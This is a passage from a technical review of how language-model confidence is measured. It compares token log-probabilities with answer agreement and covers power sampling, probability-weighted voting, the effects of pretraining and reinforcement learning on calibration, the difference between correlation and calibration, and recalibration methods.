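| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N, mean log-probability | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Power-RLOO | no result | no result | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

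Favouring probable text helped the base model on MATH500, where Power-SMC raised accuracy by 32 points, but lowering the temperature produced 24 of those points. Among low-temperature samples from the base model, picking the response with the highest total log-probability gave slightly lower accuracy than picking one at random. Picking the response with the highest mean log-probability raised accuracy by about four points. Most of the differences on GPQA are too small to interpret with only 198 questions.

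Talwar and colleagues also checked whether Power-SMC samples from the power distribution. In one run with 64 partial responses, a few soon had nearly all the weight, and the final 64 responses had only six distinct beginnings. Power-SMC's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show how accurate power sampling is. To get closer to the power distribution, they fine-tuned models to match it, a method they call Power-RLOO.

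Power-RLOO gave the best results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but for Phi-3.5-mini it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 and about as well as low-temperature sampling on GPQA. The Qwen base model collapsed into very short responses, so the table has no result for it. A ten-token reply with an average log-probability of −0.2 has a total of −2, while a 300-token solution with an average of −0.1 has a total of −30, so the short reply is more probable. Ordinary sampling still usually returns a full solution because there are so many possible full solutions that their small probabilities add up. Raising every probability to the fourth power removes much of the advantage that full solutions get from their number. The most probable response can therefore leave out the work needed to get the right answer.

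### Weighting votes by probability

A majority vote could also weight responses by their probability. Zenn and Geiping tried this with Qwen3 models on three datasets, and for low-temperature samples it was often less accurate than plain majority voting. They attribute this to the within-prompt correlations between probability and correctness, which are centred on zero. If more probable responses to a prompt are no more likely to be right, the weights add noise to the vote.

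Weighting can also throw away the information in the vote count. Suppose five responses of 200 tokens each give these answers:

| Answer | Log-probabilities of the responses | Share of plain vote | Share weighted by total probability | Share weighted by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | −25, −26, −27 | 60% | 1% | 60% |
| 36 | −20, −28 | 40% | 99% | 40% |

When votes are weighted by total probability, one response decides the result, so the vote becomes best-of-N. Geometric means give weights that are all between 0.87 and 0.90, so the result is almost the same as a plain vote.

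Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted each response in proportion to exp(c/T), where c is its confidence and T is a temperature they tuned for each model and confidence measure on a tenth of the data. With the geometric means in the example, the answer 42 gets 54% of the total weight at T = 0.05 but only 41% at T = 0.02, where a different answer wins. A very large T gives every response the same weight, as in a plain vote.

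With this adjustment, weighting by geometric mean probability improved accuracy over majority voting by 1.1% with five responses and 0.8% with ten. These are relative gains, so at 70% accuracy, 0.8% is about half a percentage point. P(True) improved accuracy more, by 1.6% and 1.1%, and ranked pairs of responses to the same question better (62.3% against 59.0%). Weighting by probability can therefore help slightly when probability helps distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question and the weights have been tuned on labelled questions. These gains don't show that untuned probabilities would help, because tuning can make the weights nearly equal when the probabilities aren't useful.

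Zenn and Geiping also took votes over power samples instead of low-temperature ones. Compared with ordinary majority voting, this mostly improved accuracy on MATH500 but lowered it on GPQA and MMLU. Weighting those votes by probability made no consistent difference.

### Small models, short responses and thinking mode

Zenn and Geiping tested models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and they limited responses to 3,072 tokens because the power-sampling methods required so much computation. This limit could affect the correlations as well as accuracy. A response that runs out of tokens is long, so its total log-probability tends to be low, and it is usually wrong because it has no final answer. Such responses would create a positive correlation even if log-probability were unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

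The main experiments also used the post-trained Qwen3 models with thinking (reasoning) mode switched off. In an appendix, Zenn and Geiping switched it on and kept the same token limit. Accuracy mostly improved on HumanEval, MMLU and MedQA but fell on the other three datasets, most of all on IFEval. They attribute the drops mainly to responses that reached the limit before giving an answer.

The appendix reports accuracy and response length for the thinking models, but not the correlation between log-probability and correctness, so it doesn't test whether the main findings hold for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues come closer to testing this with their within-question results, since they used reasoning models, but they averaged token scores instead of adding them up and didn't compare decoding methods.

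## How training changes both measures

How well a confidence score indicates correctness depends partly on how developers trained the model, since base and post-trained models differed in Zenn and Geiping's decoding experiments. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning) and often apply reinforcement learning (RL), which makes responses with a high reward more probable.

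### Why pretraining might calibrate answer frequencies

Nakkiran and colleagues found that the modal shares of base models are often well calibrated, even though pretraining scores one token at a time and never samples 50 answers to a question to check how often the most common one is right. They propose an explanation.

The training loss for a text y is its sequence log-probability with the sign reversed. If k is the answer that the text expresses, this loss has two parts:

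−log P(y | x) = −log P(k | x) − log P(y | x, k).

A loss computed from tokens has two parts. The first depends on the total probability the model gives the answer across all wordings, and the second depends on the probability it gives the particular wording, given that answer. The loss therefore also penalises wrong probabilities for meanings.

Suppose a model has a modal share of 0.70 on many questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. Now suppose the probability of every response with that answer were multiplied by 0.60/0.70, and that of every other response by 0.40/0.30. The loss would rise by 0.154 nats on questions where the most common answer is right and fall by 0.288 nats on the rest, an average reduction of 0.023 nats per question. Training should already have made an adjustment this simple if it lowers the loss. Once the modal share matches the accuracy,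 this kind of adjustment no longer lowers the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this. A model's modal shares are perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this kind whose size depends only on the modal share would lower the model's loss on those questions.

The proof doesn't show that real models have reached that point. Concluding that they have requires assuming that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn, and only weaker versions of that have been proved. The team thinks this assumption is more plausible for language models than for image classifiers, which are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers of classifiers often continue training after the loss on new data starts to rise, while developers of language models watch that loss and stop.

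### Predicting the answer before writing it

A language model can only make the adjustment token by token. Suppose "Paris" is the answer with the 0.70 share. A first token of "Paris" should become less probable by a factor of 0.60/0.70, and a first token of "Rome" more probable by a factor of 0.40/0.30. An opening such as "It's" should keep its probability if 70% of the responses that start with it still end in Paris. In general, the factor for a first token is

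g × 0.60/0.70 + (1 − g) × 0.40/0.30,

where g is the probability that a response starting with that token ends in the most common answer. Later tokens need a similar correction. The adjustment is simple only if the model can work out g as it writes, along with the modal share for the question.

Nakkiran and colleagues simplify this into a testable condition: the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own final answers from the question alone. It doesn't have to identify the right answer, so checking the condition doesn't require an answer key.

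A model can probably meet the condition when it answers a trivia question directly, but this is much harder when the answer depends on a chain of thought. In the robe example, the model would have to predict how often it will end up with 3 and how often with 2.5 before doing the working. The argument fails for a different reason after reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward instead of minimising the loss. The paper therefore predicts that calibration can fail with a chain of thought and after reinforcement learning. These predictions are weaker than the one for base models, because the theory gives no reason to expect calibration in either case but doesn't rule it out.

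### Tests on base and post-trained models

The team ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA, SimpleQA and OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-style mathematics problems. For each question, the team sampled 50 responses at a temperature of 1. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, on the two mathematics sets, a chain of thought.

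Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. These results fit the theory, because a weak model can still predict its own answers.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The clearest comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning, and one with a further stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, while DPO trains a model to raise the probability of the better of two responses relative to the other. The DPO version had higher calibration errors than the other two. The comparison holds the model family fixed, but it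 covers only one family and doesn't test RL with rewards for correct answers.

Chain of thought made calibration worse on both mathematics sets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. It made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Giving that answer more probability would have lowered the loss, but this required identifying early in the working which steps led to it. Post-trained models with a chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. More concentrated answers can therefore improve calibration on easy questions and harm it on hard ones.

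The researchers also tested the condition itself on GSM8K. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to give, without the working, the answer that the original model would have reached. Where this worked well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The worst results on both measures came from chain of thought and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This supports the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and much of the pattern could reflect a general difference between chain of thought and direct answers.

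The argument applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so it doesn't guarantee calibration on common misconceptions, where that text often repeats the wrong answer. It also applies only to sampling at T = 1, because a lower temperature would push a calibrated model's modal shares above its accuracy.

Müller and colleagues present their near-diagonal plots for long, reasoned answers as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' work. But Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect calibration in those conditions, and their experiments often found miscalibration. Part of the conflict may come from Müller and colleagues' yes-or-no format and their scoring of minority answers, which can both make agreement look better than it is.

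### Answer letters before and after post-training

A multiple-choice question that the model answers with a single letter automatically meets the theory's condition. Local and global confidence are the same for such a question, so any change in calibration affects both.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed early on that calibration on multiple-choice questions worsened after post-training. Müller and colleagues point out that the report covered only one model and did not analyse how the probabilities themselves had changed.

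Their own test of label probabilities also included base models, and instruction tuning was associated with higher calibration error in most model families. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral tended to commit to one option early in the trace, and their label probabilities collapsed as in instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models considered several options in their traces and were often calibrated at least as well as the base models.

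This difference varied more with the developer than with the model's size or architecture, so Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods caused it. They could not test this because the developers have not disclosed the details of their training. A wider spread of probabilities doesn't make a score informative. Kumaran's token score for Qwen3-235B was much less informative with reasoning switched on.

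### Why rewarding right answers concentrates a model's answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer and gives the response a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

This reward treats uncertainty differently from the pretraining loss. Suppose that for a certain type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model cannot tell the two cases apart. The table shows what happens as the model gives A more probability.

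| Probability of A | Average loss (nats) | Expected reward | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The loss is lowest when the probability of A equals how often A is right, but the reward is highest when the model always answers A. Moving from the first optimum to the second raises the modal share by 40 points but the accuracy of a single response by only 8, and the most common answer is right no more often than before. Keeping some probability on B does not increase the reward, even though B is often right.

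A model that divides its probability among a thousand correct solutions can earn the full reward, so *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in claiming that a model with the highest possible reward must put all its probability on one response. The reward does permit a collapse onto one wording, but the pressure to concentrate probability is strongest where the model has to choose between different final answers.

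In their experiment, confidence rose faster than accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, using GRPO on mathematics problems, and tested it on the 2024 AIME with eight samples per problem. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The overconfidence error, which works like ECE but counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. If confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin, accuracy rose by about five percentage points while confidence rose by about ten.

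This experiment measures confidence by token probability, not agreement. The paper defines confidence as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in a response, but the values are so high for long solutions that they probably include an adjustment for length.

### How much of the concentration comes from accuracy

Answers also agree more when a model becomes more accurate. If the share of correct samples rises from 60% to 80%, so does agreement on the correct answer, without calibration necessarily getting worse.

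In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems and tested it on 100 others, drawing 32 samples per problem at a temperature of 1. Across three training runs, GRPO lowered answer entropy by 0.164 on average and the number of distinct answers per problem by 1.30. The accuracy of a single response rose by about five points.

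A five-point gain in accuracy on 32 samples means 1.6 fewer wrong samples per problem. About three quarters of the wrong samples for a problem were distinct, so better accuracy alone could remove up to about 1.2 distinct answers per problem, which would account for most of the drop.

The team reached a similar conclusion by comparing GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own shortest correct response. This second method had the opposite effect, raising answer entropy by 0.091 and slightly lowering accuracy. When the researchers compared equal numbers of wrong answers from the two methods, GRPO's were only 2 to 3% less varied, so most of the original difference in answer variety came from the difference in accuracy. Among correct solutions, GRPO's wording was about 15% less varied, but this doesn't affect agreement on the answer.

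Training can also concentrate a model's answers on fewer options for questions the model has not yet solved. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the distinct answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B gave to their training questions during RL, and compared them with the same number of samples from each model before training. The models gave fewer distinct answers on average during RL, including on questions they had not yet solved.

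If every response to a question is wrong, all of them get the same reward, so GRPO does not favor any of them. Song and colleagues conclude that the tendency to concentrate on one answer spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. This would make wrong answers more stable but no better. However, the sets of unsolved questions may differ between the models, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

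Other training stages besides RL also reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that, averaged over 15 tasks, outputs were most varied in base models, less varied in models trained only with RL, and least varied in fully post-trained models. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, compared with 88% for models with code-based rewards. These figures describe the variety of whole outputs, so they don't directly measure how often final answers agree.

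### When the two measures move in opposite directions

Training can make a model less certain of its tokens but more consistent in its answers. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that average token entropy rose while the entropy of the final answers fell in some models trained with verifiable rewards. This could happen if a model learned several ways to start a solution that all led to the same answer.

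Whether RL raises or lowers token entropy isn't settled. GRPO lowered it in Rath and colleagues' small model, but they cite a study in which it rose in two larger reasoning models. Average token entropy is therefore a poor guide to whether RL has made a model's answers more concentrated.

Wu and colleagues also show that greater concentration can have a drawback. On a task about counting animals' legs, RL raised the accuracy of a single attempt from 4% to 28%. But with 1,024 attempts per question, the original model found a right answer to 40% of the questions and the RL model to only 30%. RL made right answers common on some questions and so rare on others that even a thousand samples missed them. If most of the RL model's samples agreed on a question where right answers had become that rare, their shared answer would be wrong.

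### Response entropy in reasoning-trained models

The evidence so far suggests that RL makes models overconfident. *Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) seems to show the opposite, since a token score separated right answers from wrong ones in reasoning-trained models but hardly at all in Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

Sharma and Chopra used token entropy to decide when a model could stop reasoning. Each model could work on a question in four steps of up to 8,192 tokens. After the first step, they calculated the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens at each position and averaged it over the response. If the average was below a threshold, the model stopped.

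The table gives the results for GPQA Diamond. Cohen's d is the difference between the mean entropies of wrong and right answers, divided by their pooled standard deviation. The last column gives an approximate AUROC calculated from d, assuming that the entropies in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Model | Mean entropy, right answers | Mean entropy, wrong answers | Cohen's d | Approximate AUROC |
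|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.403 | 0.558 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.576 | 0.728 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.864 | 1.025 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.242 | 0.255 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

The paper prints Llama's d as −0.191, but by its own formula the value should be positive. Llama's right answers had slightly lower entropy than its wrong ones, as in the other models, but the effect was much weaker. The p-value of 0.23 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5, which is consistent with either no effect or a moderate one.

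On the AIME, d ranged from 0.66 to 1.95 for the three reasoning-trained models, but each year's set has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS-120B got 86% of the 2024 problems right in the first step, which leaves about four wrong answers to estimate a mean from.

Sharma and Chopra scored one first-step response per question, so their results compare different questions rather than competing responses to the same question. Differences in difficulty alone could therefore produce a large d. Zhou and colleagues found near-chance within-question scores for GPT-OSS-20B, which suggests that this happens in at least one of the models.

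A signal about the question may be enough to decide when to stop. In a separate test of GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA, about 80% of the answers below the threshold were right, compared with about 41% of the rest. The paper's main results give 94% below the threshold, but they count the answers after all four steps, and a system that stopped early would have to return the first-step answer.

Sharma and Chopra call the separation an emergent form of "confidence calibration" and attribute it to advanced post-training. But Cohen's d measures discrimination, or how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than calibration. Their result is therefore compatible with Ma, Wen and colleagues' finding that RL increases overconfidence.

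The cause is also uncertain because Llama 3.3 70B differs from the other models in its architecture, pretraining data and reasoning style as well as its post-training. A better test would compare one model before and after RL, sampling several responses to each question. This would show whether training improved the signal and whether the improvement helped in choosing between answers.

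## Why a correlation with correctness does not measure calibration

Like Sharma and Chopra's difference in entropy, a correlation with correctness is easy to mistake for a measure of calibration. It shows whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, but calibration requires each score to match how often answers with that score are right. The table gives four invented examples.

| Confidence score | Correlation with correctness | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
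|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for 100 answers (30% right) and 0.95 for another 100 (60% right) | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.475 | 0.466 |
| 0.30 and 0.60 for the same two groups | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.60 for every answer (60% right) | undefined | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, perfectly calibrated | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.147 |

### The same ranking with different values

In the top row, confidence is 0.60 too high for one group and 0.35 too high for the other, so the ECE is their average, 0.475. Relabelling the groups 0.30 and 0.60 removes the whole calibration error. The correlation stays at 0.30 because the group with more right answers still has the higher score. (Spearman correlation and AUROC never change when a relabelling keeps all the scores in the same order. Pearson correlation, the ordinary kind, can change, but not when there are only two different scores.)

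If every answer gets a confidence of 0.60 and 60% of the answers are right, the confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no reason to trust one answer more than another. The correlation between confidence and correctness is undefined because the confidence scores don't vary.

Real scores can come close to these extremes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence measures on eleven models. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, one score based on token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.86 and an ECE of 0.58. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a score computed from the models' attention patterns had the lowest ECE of the ten measures (0.02) but was the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55.

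Agreement in Ding's GPT-4.1 models had positive correlations with correctness on GPQA, from 0.20 to 0.38, alongside ECEs of 0.22 to 0.41.

### The correlation of a perfectly calibrated score

Perfect calibration also doesn't require a high correlation. Let C be the confidence in an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that E[Y | C] = C: among answers with confidence C, a fraction C are right. It follows that average confidence equals accuracy, so E[Y] = E[C], and that E[CY] = E[C · E[Y | C]] = E[C²]. The covariance is therefore

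Cov(C, Y) = E[CY] − E[C]E[Y] = E[C²] − E[C]² = Var(C).

Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

r = Var(C) / (SD(C) × SD(Y)) = SD(C) / SD(Y).

If a perfectly calibrated model's confidence C is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, its accuracy m is 0.8. Correctness Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so SD(Y) = √(m(1 − m)) = 0.4. SD(C) is about 0.115, so the correlation r = SD(C)/SD(Y) is only about 0.29, even with perfect calibration.

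The formula cannot test calibration either. Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence in this example raises the ECE from 0 to 0.2, but the equation still holds because the correlation and standard deviations do not change.

Fitting a straight line that predicts correctness from confidence is more informative. Its slope is r × SD(Y)/SD(C), where r is the correlation, Y is correctness and C is confidence. A perfectly calibrated score has a slope of 1. For the groups labelled 0.90 and 0.95, the slope is 6, because accuracy rises by 30 points while confidence rises by five. Neither the slope nor the average difference between confidence and accuracy can be calculated from the correlation alone.

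### Narrow ranges, ties and the mix of questions

A correlation also depends on how much the scores vary. The table shows three perfectly calibrated scores, each spread evenly over a different range.

| Range of confidence | Accuracy | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.0 | 50% | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 80% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 95% | 0.13 | 0.68 |

In all three cases, an answer with confidence 0.95 is right 95% of the time. The correlation falls because answers with similar confidence have similar chances of being right. A study that keeps only high-confidence answers will therefore tend to find a weaker correlation, even if each confidence level still corresponds to the same accuracy. AUROC falls too, but less sharply.

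Ties limit how well a score can rank answers. Suppose a model's samples agree completely on 60 of 100 questions. Its answer is right on 45 of those 60 and on 10 of the other 40. The modal share is 1 for all 60 unanimous answers, so it cannot separate the 45 right ones from the 15 wrong ones. Even if the modal share ranked the other 40 perfectly, its AUROC would be only 0.80. Changing the confidence of the unanimous answers from 1 to 0.75 would correct their calibration but leave them tied.

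Changing the mix of questions can change a correlation even if accuracy at each score stays the same. If the groups with calibrated confidences of 0.30 and 0.60 contained 20 and 180 answers respectively, the correlation would fall from 0.30 to 0.18 and the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.56, although accuracy within each group would be unchanged and calibration would still be perfect. With the original labels of 0.90 and 0.95, the new mix would also lower the ECE, from 0.475 to 0.375, because the group with the larger error would make up a smaller share of the answers.

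A score can also have a high AUROC on a mix of easy and hard questions even if it separates right from wrong answers to the same question no better than chance. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the pooled AUROC is 0.90 but the within-question AUROC is 0.5.

### Correlations between bins

Some studies sort answers into bins by confidence and correlate the bins' average confidence with their accuracy. Suppose there are ten bins of equal size, evenly spaced in confidence, and accuracy rises in equal steps from 40% in the lowest to 60% in the highest. The ten points lie on a straight line, so the binned correlation is 1.0.

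For individual answers, the correlation is only about 0.13 and the AUROC is 0.57. This correlation is about equal to the standard deviation of the bins' accuracies (0.064) divided by that of single answers' correctness (0.5). Averaging within bins removes most of the variation that makes individual answers hard to predict, so the binned correlation measures how closely the averages follow a line, not how well one can judge a single answer.

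The binned correlation also depends on how many answers are in each bin. With 50 per bin, chance would move each bin's accuracy by about seven percentage points, and the binned correlation would typically be around 0.7. With 5,000 per bin it would be about 0.99, although the score is no better. A near-perfect binned correlation like the one Zenn and Geiping found on MATH500 is good evidence of a trend, but it doesn't mean that log-probability almost determines whether an answer is right.

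Neither correlation measures calibration. Both would stay the same whether the confidences in the ten bins ran from 0.40 to 0.60, with no calibration error, or from 0.90 to 0.99, with an ECE of about 0.45.

### Agreement estimated from a few samples

When there are only a few samples, the share that gives the most common answer is a confidence score with random error, which affects both correlation and calibration. Suppose a model proposes one answer to each of many questions. For each question, the probability that the model would repeat its answer and the probability that the answer is right are both p, and p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Then p is a perfectly calibrated score. In practice nobody knows p, so one draws n new samples and uses the share that repeats the proposed answer as the score.

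| Samples per question | Correlation with correctness | ECE | Accuracy when all samples repeat the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 98% |
| No limit | 0.58 | 0 | 100% |

If a model gives an answer 80% of the time, that answer has about a one in three chance of appearing in all five of five samples. The highest shares of matching samples are therefore higher, on average, than the rate at which the model gives those answers, and the lowest shares are lower. Two studies could report different correlations and calibration errors for the same model just because one drew five samples and the other 50.

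The number of questions also affects the ECE. Because the ECE ignores the sign of the differences between confidence and accuracy, chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. If 50 answers fall evenly into ten bins from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated score will have an ECE of about 0.14 on average. With 5,000 answers, it is about 0.014.

### Recalibration

If a score ranks answers well but has the wrong values, recalibration can often correct the values. It uses answers already marked right or wrong to learn how to convert the scores into better probabilities. One then tests the conversion on other answers, because a flexible conversion can fit chance variation in the first set and look better there than it is.

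Temperature scaling, which Kumaran used, adjusts the option probabilities of a multiple-choice question as a sampling temperature does. Researchers usually choose the temperature T that minimizes log loss on the labelled answers. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the original score rises. Suppose five equally large groups of answers, ordered from lowest to highest confidence, have accuracies of 30%, 50%, 40%, 70% and 90%. Accuracy drops from 50% to 40% between the second and third groups, so the method merges them and gives both a confidence of 0.45. The other groups get 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90. This method can correct more complicated errors than temperature scaling, but it needs more labelled answers.

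Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with a slope and a shift, lies between the two in flexibility. When Xia and colleagues applied it to sequence likelihood on PopQA, the average ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.28, while the AUROC stayed at 0.84. On SciQ, the ECE rose slightly, from 0.08 to 0.10, and the AUROC stayed at 0.68.

Recalibration leaves the AUROC the same if it always turns a higher score into a higher probability, because the order of the answers doesn't change. A right and a wrong answer with the same score also get the same recalibrated score. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly by creating new ties, but it adds no new information for separating answers.

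Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because it can change the order of the confidences when there are more than two options. Suppose a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.58 on one question, with 0.14 for each of three others, and 0.55 on another question, with 0.45 for one other. At T = 2, these confidences become 0.40 and 0.53, which reverses their order. This happens because the scaled confidence also depends on how probability is spread over the options the model didn't choose. The new order could be better or worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

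A conversion learned from one set of questions can also fail on another. A conversion based on the first example would change a raw confidence of 0.90 to 0.30. If the model then gets easier questions and is right on 80% of the answers with a raw confidence of 0.90, the converted confidence will be 50 percentage points too low, while the raw confidence would have been only 10 points too high.

The right correction can vary a lot between datasets. With two options, Kumaran's fitted temperatures for Gemma 4 31B would lower a probability of 0.999 to 0.71 on SimpleQA and 0.82 on MMLU-Pro.

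A correction fitted under one prompt can fail under another. Kim and Kang fitted conversions on token scores read after one prompt, then applied them to scores for the same answers read after a different prompt. This made the Brier score worse in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. With isotonic regression, it rose to about 0.32 on average whichever prompt was used for fitting, which is worse than the 0.25 for a constant confidence of 0.5. Conversions fitted and applied under the same prompt scored 0.17 to 0.20.

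### How the prompt changes which measure looks better

Kim and Kang's main question was whether token probability or stated confidence is the better measure. The table compares the two for the same answers, averaged over the 20 combinations. (The original prompt is the one that had produced the answer and the stated probability.)

| Confidence measure | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
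| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than token probability after the bare question, but a lower one after the original prompt. Token probability has the lower ECE on average after both prompts, though the results differ between models and datasets. Changing the prompt reversed which measure had the lower ECE in eight of the 20 combinations. The AUROC ranking also reversed in eight. These counts include only reversals where the 95% intervals excluded a tie after both prompts.

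The two ECEs for token probability are almost equal, but the errors are in opposite directions. The average token score was below accuracy in 18 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. How well calibrated the score looked therefore depended on how often the model was right. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above one half, and in none of those with accuracy below it. A low token score can look well calibrated simply because the model is often wrong.

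The grading rule had a similar effect. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match lowered average accuracy from 49% to 39% on the three datasets where they compared the rules. After the bare question, this changed the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability by 0.181. Token probability was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence was above it, so lower accuracy reduced the error of token probability and increased that of stated confidence. After the original prompt, both measures were too high, and the difference in ECE changed by only 0.005. The difference in AUROC changed by about 0.03 in both cases.

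The prompt also had this effect in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The effect was much smaller for most models on multiple-choice questions, probably because even the simpler prompt then told them to answer with one letter. Kim and Kang didn't test agreement or answers that followed written reasoning. But anyone comparing token probability with agreement also has to choose a prompt and a grading rule, and those choices could change the conclusion.

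### How rewording affects confidence

Xia and colleagues argue that a good confidence score should change when the meaning of an answer changes, but not when only the wording of the prompt or answer does. They measured this in three ways:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the score across ten versions of a prompt, counting only versions that led to equivalent answers.
- Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation across sampled answers with the same meaning.
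- Sensitivity compares how much the score differs between answers with different meanings and how much it differs between answers with the same meaning.

They tested token-based scores, stated confidence, scores based on the models' internal states and a separately trained predictor. They left out agreement because their own measures already require several answers to each question, so the results don't show how rewording affects the modal share.

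On SciQ and PopQA, robustness ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 and stability from 0.92 to 1.00, but sensitivity was only 0 to 0.25. The least sensitive score came from a classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model answers. It had zero sensitivity on both datasets but AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.82, presumably because it detected which questions were hard for the model.

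A simulation in the paper shows the same thing. It scored each answer by the model's chance of getting that question right, regardless of which answer the model gave. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It would help a user decide which questions to trust the model with, so Xia and colleagues go too far in calling such a score uninformative in practice. But it would not help a user choose between two answers to the same question, because both would get the same score.

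The three measures also depend on the scale of the score. Platt scaling reduced the sensitivity of sequence likelihood from 0.17 to 0.04 on SciQ and raised its robustness from 0.94 to 0.99, but its AUROC didn't change. Sensitivity fell and robustness rose probably because the recalibrated scores covered a narrower range, which makes every difference smaller. High robustness may therefore mean only that a score hardly varies.

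Sensitivity doesn't show whether the score changes in the right direction, either. It uses absolute differences and no answer key, so a score that was higher for wrong answers could do well. In the simulation, a score that was randomly 0 or 1 had a sensitivity of 0.18, about the same as sequence likelihood and P(True) on SciQ, although its stability of 0.72 did set it apart. When a question has several right answers, a change in meaning is no reason for confidence to change.

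Xia and colleagues found token scores highly robust, which seems to conflict with Kim and Kang's results. The difference probably comes from the prompts. Xia and colleagues' prompts all asked for a short answer in slightly different words, and they scored each answer with the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang saw the largest changes when they added an instruction to a bare question, which was not the prompt that had produced the answer. The change was much smaller between two prompts that both asked for a short answer. Token scores may therefore withstand minor rewording but not a change in what the prompt asks for.

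Stated confidence can depend on wording too. Kim and Kang gave models two accepted forms of the same right answer on TriviaQA, and the models' stated confidence was on average 0.114 higher for the dataset's main form than for the first alternative listed. In Xia and colleagues' tests, the stability of stated confidence was 0.98 to 1.00, but those answers came from the model itself and may have had similar wording.

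### What a study should report

A reader needs enough detail to know what the score was, how well it ranked answers and whether its values were right. A study of confidence should therefore report:

- The full prompt, the grading rule and the exact definition of the score. For token probability, this includes which tokens the researchers used, how they combined them and whether they normalised over the valid options. For agreement, it includes the number of samples, the temperature and the rule for grouping answers.
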